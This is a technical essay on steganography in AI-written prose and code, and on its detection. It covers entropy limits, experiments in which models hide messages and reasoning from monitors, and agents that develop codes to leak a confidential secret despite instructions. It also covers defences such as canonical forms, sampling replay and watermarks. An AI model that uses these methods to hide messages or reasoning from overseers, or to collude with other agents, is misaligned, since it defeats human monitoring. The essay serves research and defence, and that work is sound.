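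Bob can recompute the probability of every token, so he knows which ones were free and how much information each one carries. Most watermark detectors have only the key and the text, so they have to treat forced and free tokens alike, and this may be the largest loss in code. In Mazor and colleagues' undetectable scheme, tokens with an average of 0.08 bits of entropy match the hidden codeword at most 51.4% of the time. A reader who sees only matches and mismatches at that rate gets less than 0.0006 bits of information per token, so recovering each bit takes roughly 140 bits of entropy, even before anyone edits the text. The closeness to 128 is a coincidence, since at 0.23 bits per token the same calculation gives about 50.

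Bob's advantage depends on having the same model and exactly the same context as Alice. A code agent's context is hard to reconstruct from a published patch, but a sender who controls the servers that run the model could record the context.

Forty bits is also an average, and the patch carries much less if the model happens to take its most likely option nearly everywhere. With range coding, an unfinished message is useless because Bob cannot tell which of the remaining numbers Alice meant. A sender with only 400 tokens would therefore choose a message somewhat shorter than 40 bits.

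### What the ceiling does not cover

The ceiling assumes that the sender wants no detectable change at all. A sender who accepts some risk can hide more. Take 100 tokens, each a choice between two options at odds of 99 to 1, and suppose that Alice writes the rare option more often than the model would:

| Chance of the rare option | Bits hidden in 100 tokens | Divergence in bits | Eve's minimum miss rate if she never accuses wrongly |
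|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (unchanged) | 8.1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2% | 14.1 | 0.45 | 73% |
| 5% | 28.6 | 3.6 | 8% |
| 50% | 100 | 92 | Almost 0 |

Doubling the chance of the rare option increases capacity by about three-quarters, with a small risk of detection for a single message. The risk grows with each message. After ten such messages, the divergence is 4.5 bits and Eve's minimum miss rate is about 4%. Alice also writes twice as many unlikely tokens, which may mean more bugs in code.

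*A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* reports tripling the payload of mainstream methods by changing the token probabilities. Where the model is uncertain enough, the scheme uses three message bits to pick one of the eight most likely tokens, regardless of their relative probabilities. It hides nothing at predictable tokens, so it would have few places to hide bits in code.

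Alice can also hide more if Eve doesn't know the prompt. Suppose that half of all users ask for short code and the other half for readable code. The model writes the `^` version of the opposite-signs function 99% of the time for the first group and a comparison version 99% of the time for the second. The choice has only 0.08 bits of entropy for someone who knows the request, but someone who sees only the finished code finds the two versions equally common, so Alice can choose freely between them and hide a whole bit. Cachin describes a similar case, in which the prisoners' messages depend on a secret the warden doesn't know, and the warden can compare them only with the average over all possible secrets.

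This gives a sender only limited help, because Ashkenazi and colleagues' results suggest that most of the code's purpose can be inferred from the finished code. But details such as style instructions are harder to guess, and an outside reviewer rarely sees everything in the agent's context.

The ceiling also rises with the length of the output. At 0.1 bits per token, a sender who stretches a 400-token fix to 1,280 tokens can hide up to 128 bits, and comments or a long explanation would add entropy faster than code does. The secrecy proofs in Yan and Murawaki and in Pang and Bai don't cover this trick, because they compare texts with hidden messages to ordinary texts of the same length. A reviewer could still become suspicious because a small fix takes 130 lines.

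A message of one or two bits fits well under a ceiling of 40. In Cachin's method for sending one bit, Alice divides all the possible outputs into two groups that are about equally likely, and the message and the key together decide which group she draws from. With the opposite-signs function, the `^` version can form one group and the two comparison versions the other. If the groups' probabilities differ by δ, the divergence is at most δ²/ln 2. A split of 51% to 49% gives less than 0.0006 bits, so Eve would need to see thousands of messages before a test became reliable.

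One bit can tell another agent whether to go ahead with an agreed plan, and two bits can pick one of four plans. At 0.1 bits per token, ten tokens have one bit of entropy on average, and twenty have two. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model at 40 bits per patch would take 200 billion patches. Low entropy therefore protects well against bulk theft through code but hardly at all against a prearranged signal.

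### Complexity and perplexity

Entropy describes a distribution of possible texts, while the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a single text x is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A thousand repetitions of one line have low complexity, while a thousand random characters have high complexity because no program that produces them is much shorter than the characters themselves.

Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, applies this to a model that rewrites an existing text M₁ into a new text M₂ with the same meaning and a hidden payload P. If the two texts have a combined length of n, the paper's theorem is

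K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n)

The new text must be at least as complex as the original and the payload combined, apart from a small correction. Any substantial payload would therefore leave a trace by making the new text more complex than the original.

The proof has a gap. It defines two texts as having the same meaning if a short program can reconstruct either one from some description S. It then assumes that S, and therefore the original, can be recovered from the rewritten text, but the definition doesn't require this. Any two texts meet the definition if S contains both of them. A rewriter could then replace a long, complicated original with the payload alone, and the result would be simpler than the original.

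A weaker bound does hold. If a fixed program can extract the payload from M₂, then M₂ is at least as complex as the payload, up to a constant. Like the entropy ceiling, this limits how complex a message a text can contain, but it does not mean that the text must look unusual.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Shportko uses perplexity, which is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits, as a stand-in. The test uses the Binoculars score, which was originally developed to detect AI-written text. This score divides one model's log-perplexity by a similar quantity computed with two related models.

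In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote sentences so that each suggested one of eight colours, which encodes 3 bits per sentence. To encode red, for example, it changed "months of effort" to "months of bloodshed and effort". Another model identified the right colour for 95.7% of the sentences, and for 54.8% after they were paraphrased. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

Across 300 passages, the encoded text had an average Binoculars score of 1.65, and its paraphrases averaged 1.34. The difference is statistically significant but a weak basis for a detector, because the encoded version scored higher in only 63.3% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The test also compared the encoded text with its paraphrase instead of the original, so the paraphrasing itself may have lowered the score.

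A perplexity test is more likely to catch a sender who adds odd words than one who uses range coding. Ordinary sampling uses random numbers to pick tokens. Range coding replaces those numbers with an encrypted message that looks just as random, so the text becomes no more surprising. In Yan and Murawaki's tests with GPT-2, the median perplexity was 82.8 with hidden messages and 81.1 without. With OPT-1.3B, it was 72.7 with hidden messages and 74.1 without.

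## What experiments show about models hiding information

Range coding can use nearly all of a model's output entropy because ordinary software does the hiding and the model only supplies probabilities. A model hiding a message by itself must encode it while writing an acceptable answer, and the receiver must know the code or work it out. Entropy limits how much can be hidden in both cases, but a model working alone may hide far less than the limit allows.

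The two cases also differ in what the sender and receiver must share. According to *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024), a sender who alters existing text needs only to agree with the receiver on how to encode and decode, while schemes that sample from a model also require the same temperature and suitable keys. Tool use reduces this difference. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall et al., 2026) found that coding agents can build the sampling software themselves, which leaves agreement on a scheme as the main obstacle.

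### GPT-4 and GPT-4.5

Motwani and colleagues' tests are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4, the strongest model they tried, chose the same encoding scheme as a copy of itself about 56% of the time when the schemes were simple, but only about 16% of the time when they were complex. It could not encrypt text with a secret key without help. When a sender and receiver had to coordinate through hidden messages while an overseer read their text, they succeeded undetected about 26% of the time. The researchers concluded that monitoring would probably contain the risk for the time being, though GPT-4 did much better than earlier models.

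*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) tested whether models could pass hidden messages and reason in a hidden form. According to the summary in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026), frontier models could pass messages, but the best result for hidden reasoning was keeping track of a two-valued state through a few updates. GPT-4.5 got the final state right about 75.5% of the time with either of two hidden schemes, compared with 72.1% without one.

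Schulz and colleagues doubt that hidden reasoning explains even this small gain, because the encoding instructions also explained the task more fully than the baseline prompt did. They repeated the test with the same explanation in the baseline prompt, using seven models of similar ability because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. One scheme then had no advantage in any model. The other helped two models, by 3.7 and 5.3 points in a larger follow-up, but the text those models wrote did not contain the states they were supposed to record.

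### Encoding and decoding separately

If a hidden message fails to arrive, the sender may have encoded it wrongly or the receiver may have misread it. To tell these failures apart, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, collected 7,200 responses from three models, 400 for each combination of model and encoding rule. The messages came from *Early Signs* and included short phrases such as "media molds us". Each model tried to recover the messages from its own responses. A separate program, which had the correct message, checked whether it could reconstruct that message from the text by a fixed procedure:

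| Model | Messages the model recovered | Messages the program could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.2% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.8% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.9% | 49.8% |

The program finds only the kinds of pattern the researchers built into it. For 946 of the 4,821 recovered messages, it found neither an encoding nor the message in plain sight. In 168 other responses, it found a message the model had missed. It also found 706 messages in patterns that the encoding rules did not prescribe, 675 of them in Gemini's responses. Before the researchers added those patterns to the program, Gemini ranked last of the three models on verified encodings.

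Decoding ability varied even more than encoding ability. Given the same 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku one. Most of the difficulty was in finding the hidden symbols. In a test on 72 texts, GPT-5.4-mini reconstructed 29 messages from symbols it had extracted itself, and all 72 when the researchers gave it the correct symbols.

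A receiver can also recover a message partly by guessing. When the researchers changed one letter of the encoded message, Gemini returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases and the edited one in only four. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. The 12 letters of "media molds us" would take 56 bits if every letter were equally likely, more than the 40 bits in the 400-token patch. But a receiver that can guess a familiar phrase from some of its letters needs fewer bits, so capacity can't be inferred from these success rates.

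They do not measure secrecy either. Some responses contained a string in an obvious code, which a reviewer would probably notice.

### Agents that develop their own code

The senders and receivers in that study had the same encoding rule. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could develop a code without being given one. In its simulated security incident, the sender knows which of four network connections is malicious but has been told to keep this confidential. The sender writes an update based on a public report that does not reveal the answer. The receiver reads the update and decides which connection to block, and both agents learn whether the choice was right. A monitor checks every update against the report and blocks any that appear to disclose the answer or contain a code.

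The secret is one of four values, or 2 bits. Each model acted as sender in ten games of 60 rounds, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the receiver and the monitor. At the end, the receiver identified the secret at these rates:

| Sender | Correct | Updates the monitor let through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
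| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Sonnet 5 scored far lower because blocked updates counted as errors. Opus 5 established communication in three games and failed in the other seven, which its average doesn't show.

The receiver chose the right connection 98.8% of the time, so by Fano's inequality an update from Sol conveyed at least 1.88 of the 2 bits. A copy of Sol that had not played the earlier rounds was right only 26.2% of the time with the same updates, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The receiver had learned from experience how to interpret the sender's wording. When the researchers substituted an update written for a different connection, the receiver chose that connection in all 160 trials.

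Paraphrasing the final updates cut accuracy from 98.8% to 45%. Three new pairs whose updates were paraphrased from the first round onward were less accurate than matched pairs without paraphrasing, but still reached 75% to 87.5%.

The agents had a strong incentive to leak, because the team scored only when the receiver found the malicious connection, and they had 60 rounds to learn. The monitor saw each update in isolation, a much weaker test than Cachin's. An auditor with the whole log and the list of secrets could look for wording that varies with the secret. In a simpler version of the game, this method, applied to the final messages, produced a decoder that decoded the fourth-round messages more accurately than the receiver had at the time.

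A two-bit secret is small, but low entropy does little to prevent such short signals.

### Passing a message and reasoning in secret

Schulz and colleagues tested whether models could hide a message in innocent-looking text, and whether they could do the harder task of using such text to work through the intermediate steps of a hidden calculation. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with the usual visible reasoning turned off. In the message test, the prompt supplied ten values, each one of five symbols, totaling 23 bits. Several combinations of model and encoding scheme conveyed the message accurately in text that looked harmless to the monitor, GPT-5-mini.

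In the reasoning test, the models had to calculate the values themselves, and almost no combination was both accurate and inconspicuous. They usually encoded the first few values correctly and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the models have too much to do at once: read the last value, calculate the next one, encode it and continue the visible answer.

Most of their schemes encode values in the text's formatting. Judging whether that text is harmless does not test whether its distribution has changed, so the 23 bits cannot be compared directly with the entropy ceiling. A statistical test against the model's normal formatting might flag text that GPT-5-mini accepted.

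GPT-5.5 was able to hide reasoning in its visible work on a packing puzzle. Solving the puzzle involves trying several combinations of items and keeping the best, so the model can choose most of the combinations arbitrarily. GPT-5.5 used those choices to track a two-valued state through 24 steps and gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing intermediate steps. The other eight models in this test failed.

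Training gave similar results. With reinforcement learning, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to pass messages in ordinary answers within about a hundred steps. After 760 steps, it still encoded only 69% of values correctly in the reasoning test, but it reached 100% on the packing puzzle in about 20 steps. Models trained on worked examples instead took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps to learn hidden reasoning as to learn messaging, if they learned it at all.

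Training can also build the encoding scheme into a model, so that it needs no instructions to send a hidden message. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) examines five open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, trained to carry 32-bit secrets in their output. Their average scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by 0.8% to 6.4%. Probes of the internal layers gave clearly higher readings in the first set of trained models than in the originals. At 0.08 bits per token, a 400-token patch has an average ceiling of 32 bits, so such a secret would just fit, but the receiver would have to recover it from far fewer free choices than prose offers.

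### Comparing two readers

Cachin's test needs the distribution of ordinary text, which nobody has for an agent's reasoning. Collecting examples without hidden messages would require already knowing which ones had none, and normal reasoning varies between models. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures what a text enables its readers to do.

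They compare the suspected receiver with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. An auditor picks a task and scores each reader with and without the text. If U is the best average score that a reader can achieve, the text's usable information for that reader is

I = U(with the text) − U(without the text)

and the steganographic gap is

Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel

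A positive gap, Δ, means the text helps the receiver more than it helps the sentinel. Dividing Δ by I_receiver gives the share of the receiver's gain that the sentinel cannot get.

For example, in Dineen and colleagues' experiment, any reader would be right 25% of the time without an update. With Sol's updates, the experienced receiver was right 98.8% of the time, a gain of 73.8 points, while the copy without experience gained only 1.2 points. The difference between the two gains is 72.6 points, or 98% of the experienced receiver's gain. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how Sol would have written an innocent update.

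The gap can also reveal a message hidden by range coding, because a receiver who can decode the message and act on it will do better than a sentinel who can't, even if Cachin's divergence is zero. However, the gap is measured in task performance, so it does not give the length of the message.

Anwar and colleagues tested the definition by training models to track coin flips using codewords. For a reader that knew none of the codewords, the gap was 92% of the receiver's gain. It fell to 29% for a reader that knew half of them, and to about zero when the same model played both roles. In another test, a model conveyed loan applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries. Any capable reader could pick up the tone, so the gap was not positive and the definition did not count the tone as a hidden code.

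The auditor must be able to give the same text to the receiver and the sentinel and observe their responses safely. The effect also has to appear during the test, so an instruction to act next month could go unnoticed. The gap measured on one task can't show whether the text hides a message that serves another. If the sentinel is much weaker than the receiver, the gap can even be negative, because the sentinel may benefit more from the ordinary help in the text.

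*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to detect collusion among agents from their messages, timing and tool calls, without access to the models. Ghanem has not yet measured how well it works.

### Code, tool calls and JSON

None of these experiments measured how much a model can hide in the code, tool calls or JSON that it writes for a task. Any estimate for agent-written code is therefore an inference from entropy theory and experiments on prose.

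Two of the studies involved programming. Motwani and colleagues tested whether two copies of GPT-4 would independently write matching Python programs for encoding and decoding, and they did about 22% of the time. The programs were tools for hiding messages elsewhere. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to solve programming problems while adding a backdoor that a secret input would activate. The model used a cipher to hide the secret in its reasoning, and the researchers measured how well readers could recover it from that reasoning.

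The closest work on structured output is a case study in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026). Its examples show that the order of JSON fields and the choice between equivalent argument names can carry bits, but not how reliably a model could use them to send a message. The main measurement on a rigid format is still Kaptchuk and colleagues' test with web-request headers, where outside software did the encoding.

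Actions have been tested more directly, though not with an agent trying to hide anything. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studies web pages that get an agent to reveal private information through its requests. A choice among k addresses can carry log₂ k bits, and the order of visits to k resources can carry up to log₂(k!) bits. In the simplest version, the agent revealed one bit by making or not making a request, with 89.6% accuracy. The page's designer had supplied the encoding, so the agent didn't have to invent one.

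Experiments with prose could overstate how much an agent can hide in code, because code has fewer free choices and a poor choice can break the program. They could also understate it, because names and the order of independent statements are often arbitrary, like the combinations in the packing puzzle. Schulz and colleagues single out variable names as a channel that monitors should watch. Two names, each chosen from eight equally likely candidates, could carry six bits, three times as many as the secret in Dineen and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has tested whether two agents could learn to use names this way.

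## Fixing the form of the output: effects on hidden messages and on watermarks

A company can block a hidden message without finding it. One way is to rewrite everything an agent produces into a standard form, so that the agent's choices of wording and layout never reach the reader. This also destroys watermarks. Another way is to check that the model's random choices came out as they should have, which leaves a sender almost nothing to choose but does not destroy watermarks.

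### A tool call in canonical form

A canonical form is a single agreed way of writing content that has many equivalent versions. Suppose an agent searches a file with this tool call:

```json
{"path": "src/dates.py", "pattern": "def parse_date", "max_results": 20}
```

The fields can go in any order. A space may follow each of the three colons and two commas, and the slash may have a backslash in front of it. Suppose also that four search patterns and four limits on the number of results would work equally well.

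| Choice | Versions | Bits | Rule that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional spaces | 32 | 5 | Delete them |
| Order of fields | 6 | 2.6 | Sort the names alphabetically |
| Slash | 2 | 1 | Write it without a backslash |
| Search pattern | 4 | 2 | None |
| Limit on results | 4 | 2 | None |

The rules remove 8.6 of the 12.6 bits. The other 4 are in the values, which a formatter can't standardise without changing what the tool does. A search for `parse_date`, for instance, also finds the lines that call the function.

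These are maximums, and a model that formats JSON consistently stays far below them. The rules therefore mainly restrict a sender willing to write unusual JSON. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that applies such rules to an agent's outgoing messages and measures how much hidden information still gets through.

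### A function in canonical form

Formatters such as Black leave names and comments alone. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, went further. Their software deletes comments, type annotations and docstrings (the descriptions inside Python functions). It renames parameters and local variables `v0`, `v1` and so on, then regenerates the layout from the syntax tree. Applied to the `average` function from the section on names and layout, these rules give:

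```python
def average(v0):
    v1 = 0
    v2 = 0
    for v3 in v0:
        v1 += v3
        v2 += 1
    return v1 / v2
```

Suppose the agent had picked every name from eight equally likely candidates, added a comment in one of four wordings, and made the other choices below with equal probability:

| Choice | Bits | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the parameter and three variables | 12 | Gone |
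| Wording of the comment | 2 | Gone |
| Two optional blank lines | 2 | Gone |
| Name of the function | 3 | Still there |
| Order of the first two lines | 1 | Still there |
| Order of the two lines in the loop | 1 | Still there |
| `for` or `while` | 1 | Still there |

The rules remove 16 of the 22 bits. The function keeps its name because other code calls it. Renaming the variables does not hide the order of the first two lines. If the count had come first, it would have become `v1`, and the last line would read `return v2 / v1`.

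A stricter form could sort independent statements and allow only one kind of loop. It could never reduce all programs that behave the same to a single form, because no program can decide in general whether two programs behave the same. Even a good partial tool may be hard to find. In *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang and colleagues found no effective tool for normalising code and instead used UglifyJS, a JavaScript compressor.

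Tools that process one file at a time also can't change some choices. *Blind Watermarking of Software Repositories via Module Placement* (2026) hides 64 bits in which module holds which piece of code. The researchers renamed every local variable, inserted dead code and print statements, and wrapped code in error handling across the Django, Salt and Pylint projects without damaging any of the bits. They did not test renaming files or top-level functions, which the scheme relies on to find its bits. Similarly, if an agent could reasonably put a new function in any of eight modules, its choice can carry 3 bits that a formatter won't change.

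### What a reader can still recognise

One reason to normalise code is to stop an agent from signalling to its reviewer. A company might have one copy of a model check another copy's work, and the reviewer could let bad code through if it recognised the author. Barkhordar and Thapa asked models to pick out their own solutions to short Python problems. When GPT-5's solutions were paired with Grok 4 Fast's, GPT-5 chose correctly 81.9% of the time. After normalisation, it chose correctly only 45.2% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

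The code still contained evidence of its author. A simple classifier trained on short runs of characters told the same normalised pairs apart 93.9% of the time, which implies at least 0.67 bits about which model wrote which solution. For other pairs of models, accuracy after normalisation ranged from 58% to 96%. These are natural differences in style, not hidden messages, but they show that the rules leave more variety than an untrained model can use. A reviewer trained to recognise the agent's code might still succeed.

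### The same rules erase watermarks

The watermarked `average` function carries three bits. Renaming its variables erases the bit in the name of the running sum, and a form that also fixed the order of the lines and the kind of loop would erase the other two. Token-level watermarks are just as vulnerable, because so much of their evidence is in names and comments, and a normalised name such as `v1` is on the green list only by chance.

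Nie and colleagues tested the two most common rules separately. Random renaming of variables cut the detection rate to 21% for SWEET and 72% for ACW, an earlier scheme that marks finished code by rewriting it. Formatting with Black also defeated both, because it shifted the token boundaries that SWEET depends on and undid some of the layout changes in which ACW stores its bits. MATRIX survived both tests, but a canonical form that also standardised structure would threaten the copy of the mark that MATRIX stores in the code's structure.

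Zhang and colleagues took 158 pieces of code with a strong watermark and had GPT-4o write variants of each. They kept the variants that UglifyJS reduced to the same text as the original and ran the watermark detector on them. The scores mostly followed the distribution expected of unmarked code. A strong watermark in one version is therefore weak evidence that other versions with the same canonical form are marked, and someone who replaces the marked version with a random one of these will usually remove the watermark.

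### Recomputing the random choice

Checking the sampling leaves the text as it is. A trusted computer, the verifier, repeats the model's calculation with the same random numbers and compares the result with what the server sent. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe the procedure for a common sampling method called Gumbel-Max:

1. For each token i, the server's software computes the model's score, ℓ_i, and generates a random number, g_i, from a recorded seed.
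2. It writes the token with the highest value of ℓ_i + T·g_i, where T is the temperature. The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, which gives every token exactly its softmax probability of winning.
3. The verifier runs its own copy of the model over the prompt and the finished output. One pass gives the scores at every position.
4. It regenerates the random numbers from the seed and works out which token should have won at each position.
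5. It compares those tokens with the ones the server sent.

Suppose the temperature is 1, the token `total` has a score of 2.0 and a random number of 0.3, and `acc` has a score of 1.0 and a random number of 1.5. The totals are 2.3 and 2.5, so the server should write `acc`. If it writes `total` because that token encodes the next bit of a hidden message, the verifier detects the mismatch.

This check can catch even range coding, which preserves the model's distribution but does not produce the tokens determined by the seed. Sampling adds no randomness for a verifier who knows both the prompt and the seed. If the calculation were exactly repeatable, the output's entropy given the prompt and seed would be zero, and so would its capacity for a hidden message.

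In practice, rounding shifts the scores slightly from run to run, because the order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens' totals are 2.3000 and 2.3001, rounding can change which one is selected. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly and that the remaining positions usually had only two or three alternatives. The verifier has to accept any of the near-tied tokens, so a sender can hide bits in the choice between them.

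### How much a sender keeps

Rinberg and colleagues measured this slack for four open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated replies to 500 prompts from real chats, with each reply limited to 500 tokens. At each position, they counted the tokens the verifier would accept. If it would accept four, a sender could hide at most 2 bits there.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier limited a sender to less than 0.5% of the information that the output could otherwise carry, so stealing the model's weights would take more than 200 times as long.

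These figures are relative to a sender who can write any token, which conveys about 16 bits per token. Half a percent of that is 0.08 bits per token, the same as the lowest average entropy in Redko and colleagues' GPU kernels. The 200-fold slowdown therefore would not apply to a sender who already stays within the model's entropy when writing such code. Predictable code probably has fewer near-ties than chat, which would lower the limit, but the study did not measure code separately.

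The paper's abstract gives a false positive rate of "< 10⁻²", or below 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The plots support the lower figure, because their axis shows the percentage of legitimate tokens wrongly flagged as dangerous. If errors were independent, a 500-token reply would have a 5% chance of containing at least one false flag at a rate of 0.01%, and a 99% chance at a rate of 1%.

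Even the lower rate leads to frequent false alarms over many responses. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a version of the rule that raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. Over 250 honest responses, it raised a false alarm at least 98% of the time. Honest servers disagreed with the verifier on 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, and 41% to 87% of honest responses contained at least one disagreement.

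Their alternative keeps a running score for the whole stream of responses. It starts at 1, rises when there is a disagreement where the winning token had a clear lead, and otherwise falls. The alarm goes off at 200. If later traffic resembles the honest traffic used for calibration, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues.

This replay method detected every simulated sender who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses. A sender who knows the seed can restrict the message to near-ties, which is much harder to detect. With Qwen3-32B, replay detected such a sender every time at 0.026 bits per token. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had larger disagreements even without a hidden message, it never detected one within 250 responses, even at 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, sending a 128-bit password or encryption key takes about 4,200 tokens,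 so replay is a better defence against stealing a whole model than against leaking a small secret.

The slack also depends on the prompt. In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) found that prompts designed to raise the model's entropy reduced the slowdown to between 60 and 118 times.

### When the model itself is the sender

Replay can check whether the server ran the model correctly, but it can't detect a message that the model itself hides in its output. In Dineen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol chose wording that told its partner which connection was malicious. A verifier running the same model with the same prompt and seed would get the same wording, so replay would find no mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not cover a model that leaks information as part of its intended behaviour.

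The seed also has to come from a source that the sender cannot influence. A sender who could try 1,024 seeds and keep the output that encoded the right message could hide up to 10 bits per response, and every token would still pass the check. For the same reason, the system has to limit how often a server can restart a response.

Canonical forms remove a message from variable names, whether a tampered server or the model itself put it there, but not from a search pattern or an algorithm. Replay would catch a tampered server that hid a message in either of those, but not a dishonest model.

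### Keeping the watermark

This comparison is inferred from how the methods work, not from experiments. Rewriting destroys both a watermark and a hidden message because both are in the same free choices, and the rewriting tool can't tell them apart. With replay, a verifier who has the watermark key can tell them apart. A watermark such as Aaronson's makes each choice by a fixed rule, so the verifier can apply the same rule to predict the marked token, while a hidden message makes the server depart from that rule.

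The connection is especially close for Aaronson's watermark, because picking the token with the highest r^(1/p) is mathematically the same as Gumbel-Max sampling, with the secret key in place of the seed. For SynthID-Text, the verifier would rerun the tournament. Rinberg and colleagues say their method is compatible with existing watermarks if the verification server also holds any private key. The key could then leak from that server as well.

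A company that wants both a canonical form and a watermark could normalise the agent's code first and then have a trusted tool add the watermark, for example by using a secret key to choose the variable names. The new names would replace the agent's and carry only the company's watermark. This order protects the watermark from the company's own formatter, but not from one that a customer runs later.

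Neither approach increases the entropy available to the watermark. A 20-line patch with too little entropy for reliable detection still has too little after replay, and normalising it before marking leaves fewer natural places to embed the watermark's bits.

### What the defences cost

The most obvious drawback of a canonical form is that it makes code harder to read. Barkhordar and Thapa's rules left every model's pass@1 unchanged on the Python problems, but code full of names like `v3`, with no comments, is hard for people to review and maintain. The rules can also break working code. Renaming a parameter breaks any call that uses its old name, and removing type annotations breaks Python features that depend on them, such as dataclasses.

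A company can avoid most of this by normalising only the copy that an AI reviewer reads. That blocks signals to the reviewer, but the original code still goes into the project with any hidden message intact.

The second drawback is reduced variety. Fixing names loses little, but fixing the algorithm can rule out a faster solution or one that handles an unusual input. Setting the temperature to 0 is a cruder way to remove free choices, because ten attempts at a failing task then produce nearly the same program. Replay avoids this problem because each new seed can still produce a different solution.

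Normalisation also makes it harder to tell which model wrote a piece of code. In comparisons between GPT-5 and another model, 7% to 11% of GPT-5's normalised solutions were identical to the other model's for the same problem. For three other pairs of models, the share was 26% to 33%. No detector can tell from identical text which model wrote it. The core models' original solutions averaged only 7 to 20 lines, so longer programs would probably be identical less often, but many agent patches are about that short.

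Replay requires the company to log every prompt, output and seed, protect those logs from tampering, and run a trusted second copy of the model. For a code agent, the log must also include every file and tool result that the model read. The added computation is more modest, because a model can read a finished text several times faster than it can write one, and the verifier can check just a sample. If 1% of responses carry hidden data, checking 460 chosen at random gives a 99% chance of including at least one that does.

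## How agent-written code is marked and traced in practice

Canonical forms and replay help a company that runs its own agents. Anyone else who wants to know whether an agent wrote a piece of code has to rely on a watermark from the model's provider or on accompanying records from the software around the model. These records work even when the model's output has too little entropy for a watermark.

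### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the method is a version of SynthID-Text, the tournament scheme that Google published in 2024. It adds no characters or tokens and changes only the source of randomness used to choose each token. According to BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text*, Anthropic has not said which settings it uses, so outsiders can't calculate how strong the watermark is.

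Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text because much of it has to be exact. The watermark can still affect word choice where that choice is arbitrary, as in a comment.

Tournament sampling produces this result without a special rule for code. BLOPIG gives the example of a token with a probability of 94%, which fills nearly every place in the tournament and so usually wins whatever the key. If the other candidates have probabilities of 5% and 1%, the winner of a single round has a watermark value of 1 in 52.8% of cases, compared with 62.5% when two tokens are equally likely. A text of such choices would have to be about 19 times as long as a text of choices between two equally likely tokens to give the same z-score.

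SWEET's detection rate dropped sharply on code without its comments and explanations, which showed that a mark mostly in comments is easy to lose. Anthropic gives no detection rates of its own for code or prose.

Ordinary edits also weaken the mark. Because the published version of SynthID-Text seeds each token choice with the four preceding tokens, one changed token can spoil the evidence at five positions. If a variable's name appears once every ten tokens, renaming it can remove half the evidence in the file.

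Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, including Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The watermark applies beyond Anthropic's chat product. It is also used in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in the API that developers use to build their own agents, and in versions of Claude sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to Europe.

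The watermark may be unreliable in six older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) if a customer changes the temperature or either of two settings that restrict which tokens the model can choose. Someone who builds an agent on one of these models can therefore weaken the watermark without editing any text. Opus 5 prevents this by rejecting non-default temperatures.

Few people can check for the mark. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's detector is in private preview for regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups. Some businesses that must check their own Claude output also have access. A volunteer open-source maintainer who receives a suspicious patch does not clearly belong to any of these groups.

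A positive result means Claude probably processed the text at some point. It can't distinguish code that Claude wrote from human code that Claude heavily edited. If an agent moves an existing function to another file, it writes every token again but has almost no choice about any of them, so the moved function should carry almost no mark. A negative result proves little, since the text may be too short or come from another company's model.

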